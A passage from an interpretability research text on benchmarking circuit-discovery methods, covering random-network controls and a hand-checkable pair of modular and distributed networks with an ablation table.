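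Having only one circuit per network is a particular problem for questions about modularity. A method could find the whole circuit without showing that it can tell two skills apart, because the network has only one. We also need to know what a method reports when there is no circuit to find. The collection can't show this, because every network in it contains a circuit, and precision only measures how many of the reported edges are correct.

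Networks with random weights are a simple check, and some methods do badly on them. Using nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues found algorithms in random networks, as described earlier. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. An automated procedure described each feature in words, then checked whether the description predicted which texts activated the feature. The scores were similar for trained models and versions with randomised weights. Features with convincing descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned separate parts for the concepts described.

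A random network usually can't do the task, however, so a method could pass this check just by detecting that the network performs badly. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) provides a harder control by showing that transformers with random internal weights can learn arithmetic and memorisation tasks when only their input and output layers are trained. A method would be wrong if it reported that training had built an addition module in the middle layers of such a network, because training didn't change those layers. But the random layers might by chance contain a part that the trained input layer learned to use, so the network isn't a clear example of distributed knowledge.

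### A matched test

The most direct test would use two networks that behave identically, one modular and one distributed. Here is a pair small enough to check by hand, in which each network stores three facts. When we ask about one fact, its output should be 1 and the other two outputs should be 0.

Network A has three hidden units, one for each fact. Network B has two, and represents the facts as three evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To compute the output for a fact, it multiplies each hidden activation by the matching coordinate of that fact's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For the second fact, the total is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the right output and −0.5 for each of the others, which become zero, so the answer is exactly right. The table shows the score for each fact after different deletions.

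| What we delete | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| The first fact's direction in the hidden layer | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.75, 0.75 |
| The weights from the first fact's input | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

In network B, deleting the first fact's direction also weakens the other two, and no linear change of coordinates avoids this. Accuracy would not reveal the weakening, because a right answer's score of 0.75 is still higher than the wrong answers' scores of zero. The facts overlap at the level of subspaces, but we can still remove them separately at the level of weights. Whether the network's knowledge counts as modular therefore depends on the level, and researchers should state which level their method tests.

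A full test would need many pairs of larger networks. The researcher would match the outputs and sizes of the networks in each pair (adding an idle unit to network B would be enough) and hide which was which. The researcher would also count the errors on each kind separately, because a method that called every network modular would be wrong only about networks like B. Existing benchmarks mostly measure success on networks like A.

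Lindner and colleagues' compression partly meets this need, because it produces a tidy version and an overlapping version of the same program. The two versions would also have to behave the same way, and compression can introduce errors. Ordinary trained networks would be harder to use as the distributed half of a pair, because a network that looks messy, such as the one Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull, might be tidy in coordinates that nobody has tried. We can rule this out for network B, because three facts can't have three independent directions in a two-dimensional space.
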